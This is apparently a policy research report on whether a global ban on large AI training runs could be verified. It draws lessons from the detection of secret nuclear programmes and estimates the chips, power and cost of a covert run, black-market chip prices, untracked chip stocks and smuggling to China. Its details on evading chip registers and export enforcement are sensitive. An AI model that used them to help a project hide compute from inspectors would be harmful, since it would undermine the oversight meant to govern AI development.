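Outsiders confirmed five of the eleven programmes before there was a weapon: Iraq's nuclear programme, both Iranian entries, Libya's centrifuges and Syria's reactor. All five were attempts to make nuclear material, which takes years and large equipment. Outsiders confirmed none of the chemical or biological programmes that early. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a similar difference within nuclear programmes. Inspectors have concentrated on the making of nuclear material because it produces emissions or needs large infrastructure, whereas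 a weapon can be assembled in small laboratories.

For AI, the slow and visible stage would be gathering chips and building somewhere to run them. A comparison with the lags in the table should start from the first hidden chip, since those lags also begin years before the last step. A four-month training run alone could start and finish well within even the shorter of the two median lags. A project that already had its chips would avoid much of the earlier risk of detection.

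### How accurate were the intelligence agencies?

Two groups of researchers have measured how well intelligence agencies judged nuclear programmes, and their results seem to conflict. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, examined American estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. Koch reports that Montgomery had counted nine overestimates among 16 countries by 2010. Montgomery and Adam Mount published the finished study, *Misestimation*, in 2014.

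Alex Bollfrass, writing for the political science website Good Authority, used American, British and German archives and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time. From the 1960s onwards, when the agencies erred, they underestimated a programme ten times as often as they exaggerated it.

The difference probably comes in part from what they counted. Montgomery gave each country one overall verdict, while Bollfrass scored individual estimates, and a country can have dozens of accurate estimates and one that is badly wrong. Some of the verdicts have also held up poorly. Montgomery counted North Korea among nine overestimates, and to the extent that this rested on doubts about enrichment, the plant at Yongbyon proved it wrong within months.

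An accuracy of over 90% is also weaker evidence that analysts can detect secret programmes than it seems. If five out of 100 countries had a secret programme, an analyst who always answered "no programme" would be right 95% of the time and miss all five. Bollfrass's estimates covered more than a yes or no, but the rarity of real programmes inflates anyone's score.

The agencies have at least shown that they can learn. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable assessments were correct, and accuracy rose from very low in the early ones to very high in the later ones. According to the study's online appendix, analysts in the 1950s wrongly attributed such intentions to seven countries at least twice each. An agency new to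 judging secret AI projects might raise similar false alarms.

Bollfrass also found that intelligence was better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites. This supports including a register of chips in an AI agreement, because a register would make it harder to run a secret project alongside declared ones. But intelligence agencies did worse on programmes that relied heavily on imports. They watched A. Q. Khan buying equipment for Pakistan and still underestimated how far Pakistan had got. Purchases from foreign suppliers may reveal that a programme exists but not how close it is to success, and a government needs to know both when deciding whether to act.

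### What the record leaves out

These figures leave out any secret programme that nobody ever discovered. If outsiders eventually expose four in five, 20 known programmes imply five unknown ones, but nobody can tell from the known ones whether four in five is right. Inspectors face a similar limit. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, they can check declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but undeclared stocks could still exist.

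Because programmes can take years to discover, the gap is larger for recent years. A table drawn up in 1988 would have left out most of what mattered about Biopreparat, Iraq's enrichment programme and South Africa's bombs, all of which were running at the time. The median lag for discovered programmes is probably too short, because it excludes programmes that are still hidden and whose lags are still growing.

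The closest thing to an independent check comes when a government falls and its successor opens its sites. Libya's hidden shells were found this way, and more may be found at Syria's unexamined sites, but searchers in Iraq found no weapons stocks. Three collapsed governments are not a representative sample, but they suggest that hidden remnants can survive even where outsiders already know about the main programme.

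In *Seeking the Bomb*, another review of Narang's book, Shaw (2022) points out that the book excludes states that never seriously considered nuclear weapons. Its cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often governments suspected innocent states. The false alarm over Kumchang-ri is well known because it caused a diplomatic crisis, but most mistaken suspicions probably remain in classified files.

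Khan supplied Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea, so these cases also count as fewer than four independent tests of secrecy. And each discovery changed the conditions for the next programme. Allison and Herzog note that the big improvements in nuclear detection came after crises. Iraq's exposure led to the Additional Protocol, and the Khan affair led to better tracking of trade and shipping. An AI inspectorate would start without that experience, so it would be at its weakest when the first state cheated. The nuclear record of the past thirty years would therefore understate that state's chance of staying hidden.

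### What happened after discovery

Discovery alone stopped very few of these programmes. The United States learned of Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1960 and knew much about Pakistan's enrichment plant by the end of the 1970s. Israeli officials said their site was a textile factory, and Pakistan said its own was goat sheds. Washington accepted such stories because both countries were useful to it in other ways. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Pakistan became the route for arming the Afghan resistance. According to Narang, the Reagan administration shielded Pakistan's programme from foreign powers and from the US Congress.

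In Narang's account, China similarly sheltered North Korea. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, well over a decade after the IAEA caught it making a false declaration. Every state that sprinted or had a great power's shelter got the bomb, though their programmes were often the least secret.

Pressure worked where the violator depended on the country that caught it. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea choose between its weapons programme and its alliance, and South Korea gave up the programme. Taiwan backed down too, then resumed some of the work. It stopped for good in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist who was a CIA informant left for the United States.

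Military force has a more uneven record. Bombing ended Syria's reactor project in one night. After Israel's 1981 attack, Iraq pursued a larger and better hidden programme. Iran's nuclear sites have been bombed in two wars, and inspectors can no longer say where its most dangerous material is.

Even so, delay can be useful. Shaw concludes from Narang's book that nobody can stop a determined state forever, and that one of the two main things outsiders can do is gain time for its politics to change. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, judges that efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful so far, though it gives new reasons to doubt that this will last. Delay is less useful against an AI project that needs only months more, or whose owners could copy the result to another site before anyone arrived.

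Most of the states Narang classes as hiders hid because a stronger country could bomb, sanction or abandon them. The United States and China, whose cheating would do the most damage to an AI ban, are not in that position. The nearest precedent for them is the Soviet Union, which never admitted what Biopreparat was for, even after a defector exposed it.

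## What would a secret training run need, and how much would secrecy add to the cost?

A training run just big enough to break the strictest proposed ban would take about 290 H100 chips and 100 days. Repeating the largest run whose size is publicly known would take about 146,000 chips over the same period. Secrecy would make either run more expensive, mainly by raising the price of chips. But the smaller one would still cost only tens of millions of dollars, and the United States or China could pay for the larger one.

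### Chips and electricity

The number of chips follows from a short formula:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (speed per chip × utilisation × seconds).

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a run achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second, so at 40% utilisation it manages about 4 × 10^14. A period of 100 days has 8.64 million seconds, in which each chip completes about 3.42 × 10^21 FLOP. The two runs therefore need:

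10^24 ÷ (3.42 × 10^21) ≈ 290 chips

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (3.42 × 10^21) ≈ 146,000 chips.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. With 8-bit arithmetic, half of peak speed and four months instead of 100 days, as few as 100 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP. Less favourable assumptions are also reasonable, particularly for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because generating those attempts uses the chips inefficiently.

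An H100 draws up to 700 watts. To estimate a whole site's power use, Epoch AI, a research institute, multiplies the chip's power by 2.03 for other computing hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, then takes three-quarters of the result because average use during training is below the peak. This gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, roughly what an average American home uses. The smaller run would draw 0.4 megawatts on average and the larger one 190 megawatts, with the larger site needing nearly 250 megawatts at peak.

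Newer chips need less electricity for the same work. In a study of how big a national AI project could get, Epoch AI extrapolated hardware trends and estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, or under 0.3 kilowatts each. The power figures in this section are therefore too high for a project with the latest hardware.

The table applies the same assumptions to training runs of other sizes. Its last column uses a price of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power equipment. Epoch AI's figures imply this price for the largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It is only a rough guide for the smallest projects, which might fit into an existing building.

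| Size of run | H100s for 100 days | Average power | Cost to build openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed limit | 290 | 0.4 MW | $15 million |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, gpt-oss-120B | 1,500 | 1.9 MW | $73 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 | 146,000 | 190 MW | $7.3 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed limits | 292,000 | 380 MW | $15 billion |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a possible frontier run in late 2026 | 1.5 million | 1,900 MW | $73 billion |

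### Breaking the ban and reaching the frontier

Reaching the frontier takes hundreds of times more compute than breaking the strictest ban. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would use only a fifth of the compute that Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

The largest run in Epoch AI's records is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI bases its estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP largely on public statements by xAI, which it says are often vague. It also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102,500 H100s running for 100 days. Together, the two estimates imply 57% utilisation, compared with the 40% in the table. Either estimate could be off, so a run of this size might need 100,000 to 150,000 chips for 100 days.

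Developers have probably done larger runs since, but they rarely publish how much compute they used. According to Epoch AI, the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the largest run of late 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. That may be too high, because the New Carlisle site, which has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, would need about seven months for such a run at 40% utilisation. In 100 days it could do 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

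The estimate for 10^27 FLOP is fairly close to one from Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, who told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of that size would take at least 200,000 chips and probably more.

A ban would stop legal development at whatever level it had reached. A covert project would have to surpass that level to threaten other countries, so the later the ban began, the more compute the project would need using the methods of the time.

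### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run is a small part of developing a model. Developers first try out ideas in smaller runs, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final run's share of that spending at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had just disclosed their research spending to sell shares in Hong Kong. For OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier estimate for 2024.

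Final training runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. For the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates of spending on final runs convert the FLOP used to train each released model into chip-hours, then multiply by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of its training total comes from a guess about one video model. Without the company's video models, its share falls to about 12%.

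So if all the chips cost about the same per hour, the whole research effort used between four and ten times as many chip-hours as the final runs. A project wouldn't need four to ten times as many chips, though, because it could run experiments before and after the main run. Under the table's assumptions, the Grok 4 run takes 351 million chip-hours. Four to ten times that, spread over a year, would require roughly 180,000 to 420,000 chips.

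A secret project might skip some experiments by copying what others had learned. Denain and Wu checked whether companies behind the frontier spend less on exploration, as this would suggest they should. MiniMax fits the pattern, and Anthropic says it had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the effect is real. Copying would also help a project only until it caught up with others. If the ban were working, a project trying to go further would have nobody to copy and would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

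### Staff, data and running the model

Epoch AI has also broken down the total spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their share prospectuses. Anthropic's figures are less reliable because they come from press reports of its projections near the end of 2025.

| Company and period | Total spending | Research compute | Compute for running models | Staff | Other |
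|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30%, including other | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

Research compute is the largest expense at all three companies. Staff are also expensive, but cost much less than chips. The breakdown does not list data separately, and research compute already includes the cost of generating synthetic data.

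Running a finished model (inference) would probably cost a secret project much less than it costs a company. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but it was serving around a billion people. A covert project would have no customers, though it would still want to use its model, perhaps to write software or speed up its own research. It could use the training chips for this once the run was over. The number of chips it would need depends on what the model was for, and there is no good public estimate.

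Even 420,000 chips would be a modest number for a frontier company. At the end of 2025, by the same Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, about 615,000. The companies have added more since. Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A secret project with 420,000 chips could repeat a training run like Grok 4's. Without a ban, it would fall further behind these companies every year, but it could take the lead if everyone else obeyed a ban.

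### The price of a black-market chip

The best evidence on the cost of secrecy comes from China, where companies buy smuggled American AI chips that the United States bans from export there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on indictments and press investigations, suggests that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Both prices are available for two of its cases. One dealer sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, about 106% above the manufacturer's price of $50 million. Another sold 4,800 chips for $230 million, about 28% above the manufacturer's price of $180 million.

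CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes another order, in which 2,400 H100s with their servers cost $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. Scher and colleagues put the ordinary price in 2025 at about $31,000.

Prices rose sharply in 2026. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million ($1 million) by the end of April. The American list price was around $550,000, so the premium rose from almost nothing to about 80% in a few months. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* summarises Financial Times reporting that the price later passed 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). It puts the usual American price at $400,000, which would make the smuggled server almost three times as expensive.

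Tighter enforcement was one cause of the price rise. American authorities had arrested a co-founder of Supermicro, a large server maker, and smuggling became harder. But demand from Chinese technology companies was also strong, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that Chinese customs officers were holding up chips that the United States had approved for sale. Even servers built on the A100, a chip about five years old, had roughly tripled in price. The data can't separate the effect of the crackdown from that of general scarcity.

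These are measured prices, but applying them to a global ban takes guesswork. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise. Under a global ban they would have to hide from their own police too, which should push prices up. But the ban would also end the most profitable legal use of the chips, so some owners might sell them cheaply.

If secrecy doubled the price of the chips, it would add about $9 million to the cost of the smallest violation and $4.6 billion to the cost of a run like Grok 4's. The larger figure assumes that sellers could supply about as many chips as CNAS estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024.

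### Slower, less efficient and harder to staff

The other costs of secrecy are much less certain, because no one has published measurements from a secret AI data center.

A hidden site would probably use its chips less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state breaking a ban might spread its training over many smaller sites, which have to exchange data over slower connections. The closest available estimate is for legal companies with inferior hardware. Denain and Wu assume that MiniMax and Z.ai reach 15–35% utilisation in the main stage of training, because the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has slower memory and slower links between chips. At 25% utilisation rather than 40%, the smallest violation would need about 470 chips and a run like Grok 4's about 234,000. Because the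 estimate is an assumption about ordinary companies, these figures show only how sensitive the number of chips needed is to utilisation.

Large AI data centers take a long time to build, even without secrecy. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports build times from project approval to the first running chips. The typical time was 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary more. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years to open a smaller site in Mumbai.

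A government building in secret could ignore its own planning rules and give itself priority for electricity. It would also have to limit which contractors knew about the project and might have to buy equipment indirectly. South Africa's bomb-makers made many of their own parts for secrecy, which slowed them down. A secret 190-megawatt site would probably take longer to build than a good commercial one, but putting the delay at one year or three would be a guess. A 0.4-megawatt site would need no large construction project, so the delay could be small.

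Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs an American 100-megawatt data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Most of this wouldn't apply to a secret project, since the main loss is revenue from customers. But a secret project could lose some of its chips' useful life. Commercial developers usually receive chips at the end of construction, while a project that gathered its chips before a ban began might have to store them. In Epoch AI's model of data center costs, owning servers for a year costs 24% of their purchase price, counting both wear and the cost of capital. At that rate, storing 146,000 chips for a year would waste about $1.1 billion.

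Hiring is the hardest cost to estimate in money. A secret project couldn't advertise, and it would have to persuade skilled people to give up publishing and perhaps foreign travel. Staff would normally account for 15–30% of spending, so doubling their pay would raise total costs by 15–30%. The bigger risk is that the project couldn't hire the people it needed at any salary, in which case it would work more slowly or waste more compute on bad experiments.

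### What a government could afford

The smallest violation would cost around $24 million with the chips at double price. That is much less than the $100–200 million that Libya is thought to have paid the Khan network for a nuclear programme that never worked. Experiments would add to the cost, but the project could run them on the same chips if it was willing to take longer. Almost any government and many companies could afford this.

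Openly building a full project at the scale of Grok 4, with 180,000 to 420,000 chips, would cost $9–21 billion at the table's rate. Doubling the price of the chips would raise this to roughly $15–34 billion, before staff and any loss of efficiency. That is more than Davis and Kay's estimate for Iraq's entire nuclear effort, though theirs is in older dollars. North Korea could hardly afford it, since its whole economy produces perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. China could, since the project would take 6–14% of its official 2025 defence budget of about $250 billion. The largest American technology companies are spending some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

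The United States and China might not have to pay black-market prices, because both already have large numbers of chips on their territory. The main cost of diverting them would be the income they could earn from legal use, which for 180,000 to 420,000 H100s rented at $2 an hour each would be about $3–7 billion a year. Either government could afford to give that up. It would be harder to keep so many chips out of the register without anyone noticing.

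## Where could hidden chips come from, and how many are unaccounted for?

A covert project could make its own chips, divert new ones before they reached a registered site, or hold back some that already existed when the ban began. Nobody can yet make frontier AI chips in a secret factory, and inspectors could follow new chips out of the few factories that make them. The existing stock is the bigger problem. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and the total will probably more than double during 2026. Analysts can name the owners of most of these chips, but there is no public list of where the chips are.

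### Why a secret factory is not feasible yet

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The most advanced dies depend on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, and the three memory makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The last step, advanced packaging, joins the memory to the dies. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale.

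A secret manufacturer would have to reproduce all of these stages. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this infeasible today because the factories are so large and complex, and they expect it to remain infeasible in the coming years.

Secret factories would become more practical if a dangerous model needed less compute, because simpler chips would then be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that even a simple chip factory would be larger and easier to find than the data center that used its chips, so the search for data centers would fail before the search for factories did. This is a good argument about secret factories, but it doesn't cover a state that makes AI chips in known factories.

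### China's chip industry

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. Huawei's newest chip performs about half as many operations a second as an H100, which first shipped in 2022, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

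Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei. About a third of its 2026 chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. American export controls also keep ASML's best chipmaking machines from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes dies for Huawei. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own equivalents before 2030.

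Huawei is a weak competitor to Nvidia, but its output is large compared with what a ban would forbid. Chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s could complete six training runs the size of Grok 4's at the same time in 100 days. Even 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for one such run.

Inspectors would therefore have to work inside Chinese chip factories, and China would want the same access to the factories that supply Nvidia. Even if inspectors could account for Huawei's 2026 output to within 1%, they would still be unsure about 8,800 H100-equivalents. In 100 days, that many could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is thirty times the strictest proposed limit but only 6% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Inspectors would also have to count faulty chips, because chip factories discard many of them. In South Africa, poor measurements of waste uranium made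 it much harder to check the country's uranium total.

The supply chain has also leaked before. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. CNAS notes that TSMC came under investigation for helping make chips for Huawei. Chips can be counted at the source because there are so few manufacturers, but someone still has to check who the customers really are.

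### The 4.5 million without a named owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and warn that the other 4.5 million leave room for hidden facilities. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI puts all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million in that unit. Epoch AI did not trace the 4.5 million to specific owners, but they are not missing in the way that Iraq's growth media were.

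Of the 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as a group. About 400,000 of these are Nvidia chips that China bought legally, and most of the rest are Huawei chips.

Epoch AI calculates the remaining 3.36 million by estimating total sales, mostly from the chip designers' revenue, and subtracting the shares of the largest known customers. It thinks that smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of these chips. Cloud companies rent out their chips, so they have little reason to hide them. National AI projects in countries such as Canada, France and Britain also account for some of the 3.36 million, as does Tesla, which told investors in 2025 that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training.

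More research can shrink the unnamed group. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist AI cloud companies, has published its chip numbers and electrical capacity. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and checked part of the estimate against the company's revenue. An inspectorate with access to confidential sales records could estimate the holdings of many more owners.

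Mistakes in the subtraction also end up in the remainder. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which inflated the remainder by around 1 million H100-equivalents. That error was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled to China.

An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI estimates Microsoft's chip holdings mainly from analysts' belief that the company provides about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and nobody outside Microsoft has counted the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15% of the world's chips, though it looked only for large and visible ones. A ban would require owners to declare where their chips are. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end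 of 2025, so honest declarations from those five companies would cover most of it.

The count in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the five largest designers and includes chips that have since worn out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026) adds about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese designers, which would be enough for another training run the size of Grok 4's.

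Many chips are also between the factory and the data center at any time. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million chips sold were operating at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes three months. The other 4 million or so were on their way to a data center or waiting for one to be ready. If a ban had begun then, inspectors would have had to find them on ships and in warehouses and server factories.

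### The count at the end of 2026

Nvidia alone will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which is more than the 20 million the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Google's chip supplier, Broadcom, shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents between July and September, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Adding only these two figures to the 20 million gives 45 million, so the true total for the end of 2026 is probably higher. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

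A 1% error in the total of 45 million would be 450,000 chips, enough for three simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the compute sold since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. If the American share still holds, 1% of the chips in the United States would be about 324,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the highest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP, in 100 days. China would therefore have even more reason to worry about hidden American chips than the United States would have to worry about hidden Chinese ones.

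Nvidia's 2026 chips have, on average, about four times the computing power of an H100, so inspectors would have fewer chips to count than these figures suggest. But a violator would also need fewer, since about 75 of them could replace the 290 H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

### How many chips have been smuggled to China?

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have evaded these restrictions on a large scale, which is the best current evidence of how well governments can track AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total compute.

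Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user there. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists have reported as diverted or unaccounted for, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went.

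Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then scaled the result up to include smuggling that nobody has detected:

total smuggled = known smuggling ÷ share detected.

If 300,000 H100-equivalents were known for certain, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 375,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million. Epoch AI used roughly this range, with a middle value of 25%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This approach gave a median of about 530,000.

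For the second approach, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, but a typical dealer might sell anywhere from 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After allowing for buyers who import chips without a dealer, Epoch AI arrived at a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The final estimate averages simulations from the two approaches, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the real uncertainty may be wider than the published range.

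| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

CNAS and Epoch AI have similar estimates for 2024. Epoch AI's headline figure is much higher mainly because it includes 2025, when smuggling grew and the chips became more powerful. But the estimates in the table are not independent. Epoch AI based its model of the Chinese market largely on the one from CNAS, and ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 directly. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, after a single prosecution, the Supermicro case, became public.

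*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, covers only what appears in open records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data from 2023 to 2025 also show 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million. If the shipped chips had about the same average price as the purchased ones, the purchases and shipments total roughly 500 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate.

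Kondi writes that the findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The findings set a minimum but can't be used to choose between the estimates of 290,000 and 1.6 million. Even 500 chips as fast as the H100 could exceed the strictest proposed limit in about two months.

### How investigators found the cases

The US Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the export controls. It finds violations through trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' voluntary disclosures and checks on buyers abroad, according to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). American authorities have also put location trackers in selected shipments, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*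 (2025).

Journalists found much of the remaining evidence by talking to sellers, who can advertise openly in China. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Such evidence would be scarcer under a global ban.

Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Two countries can record the same trade differently, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it can help investigators decide where to look.

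In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that American authorities have also arrested the owner of a California technology company, alleging that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China. None of these charges is proof of guilt.

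These cases came to light sooner than most secret weapons programmes. The 2026 Supermicro indictment covered shipments from April and May 2025, about a year earlier. BIS knew even sooner, because it had stopped some of the shipments long before the charges became public. But the known cases may be the easiest to detect. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, since catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals. By then the chips from those deals may have been running in China for months.

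### Would a ban do better?

Enforcement of export controls has been weak. CNAS put BIS's yearly budget for enforcing them at $55 million and the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases at $140 million. The agency was still short of staff in April 2026, according to CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). It also has to police sales in which a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, mostly outside the United States, before it reaches its user.

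The Chinese government has little reason to help enforce American export controls. But if both countries joined a ban, each would be counting its chips and would want to know about the other's. Chinese and Malaysian officials could compare customs records as shipments arrived, instead of leaving outside researchers to notice a gap later. The United States and China could also require every manufacturer to report each chip's serial number and destination.

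But a ban would need to catch more than export controls do. Feldgoise says preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that the goal is to disrupt large smuggling rings. Disrupting them might be enough to enforce the loosest proposed limits, but not the strictest one, which a few hundred chips could exceed.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, and that people will get around any single point of control. The smuggling figures support this criticism of export controls, but they are weaker evidence about a ban, because smugglers could divert chips from a huge legal market that factories kept supplying. A ban could shrink that market or stop production altogether. Better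 algorithms are the harder problem, because they increase what the chips already in circulation can do.

Those existing chips would be the hardest part of the stock to recover. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate could do four training runs the size of Grok 4's at once if someone gathered them in one place. Nobody knows how concentrated they are, and ChinaTalk doubts that all of them are usable in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. Many are probably in ordinary commercial data centers, where an honest Chinese government could find them by requiring owners to register them. An amnesty for breaches of the old export controls would help, because owners might otherwise hide the chips to avoid punishment.

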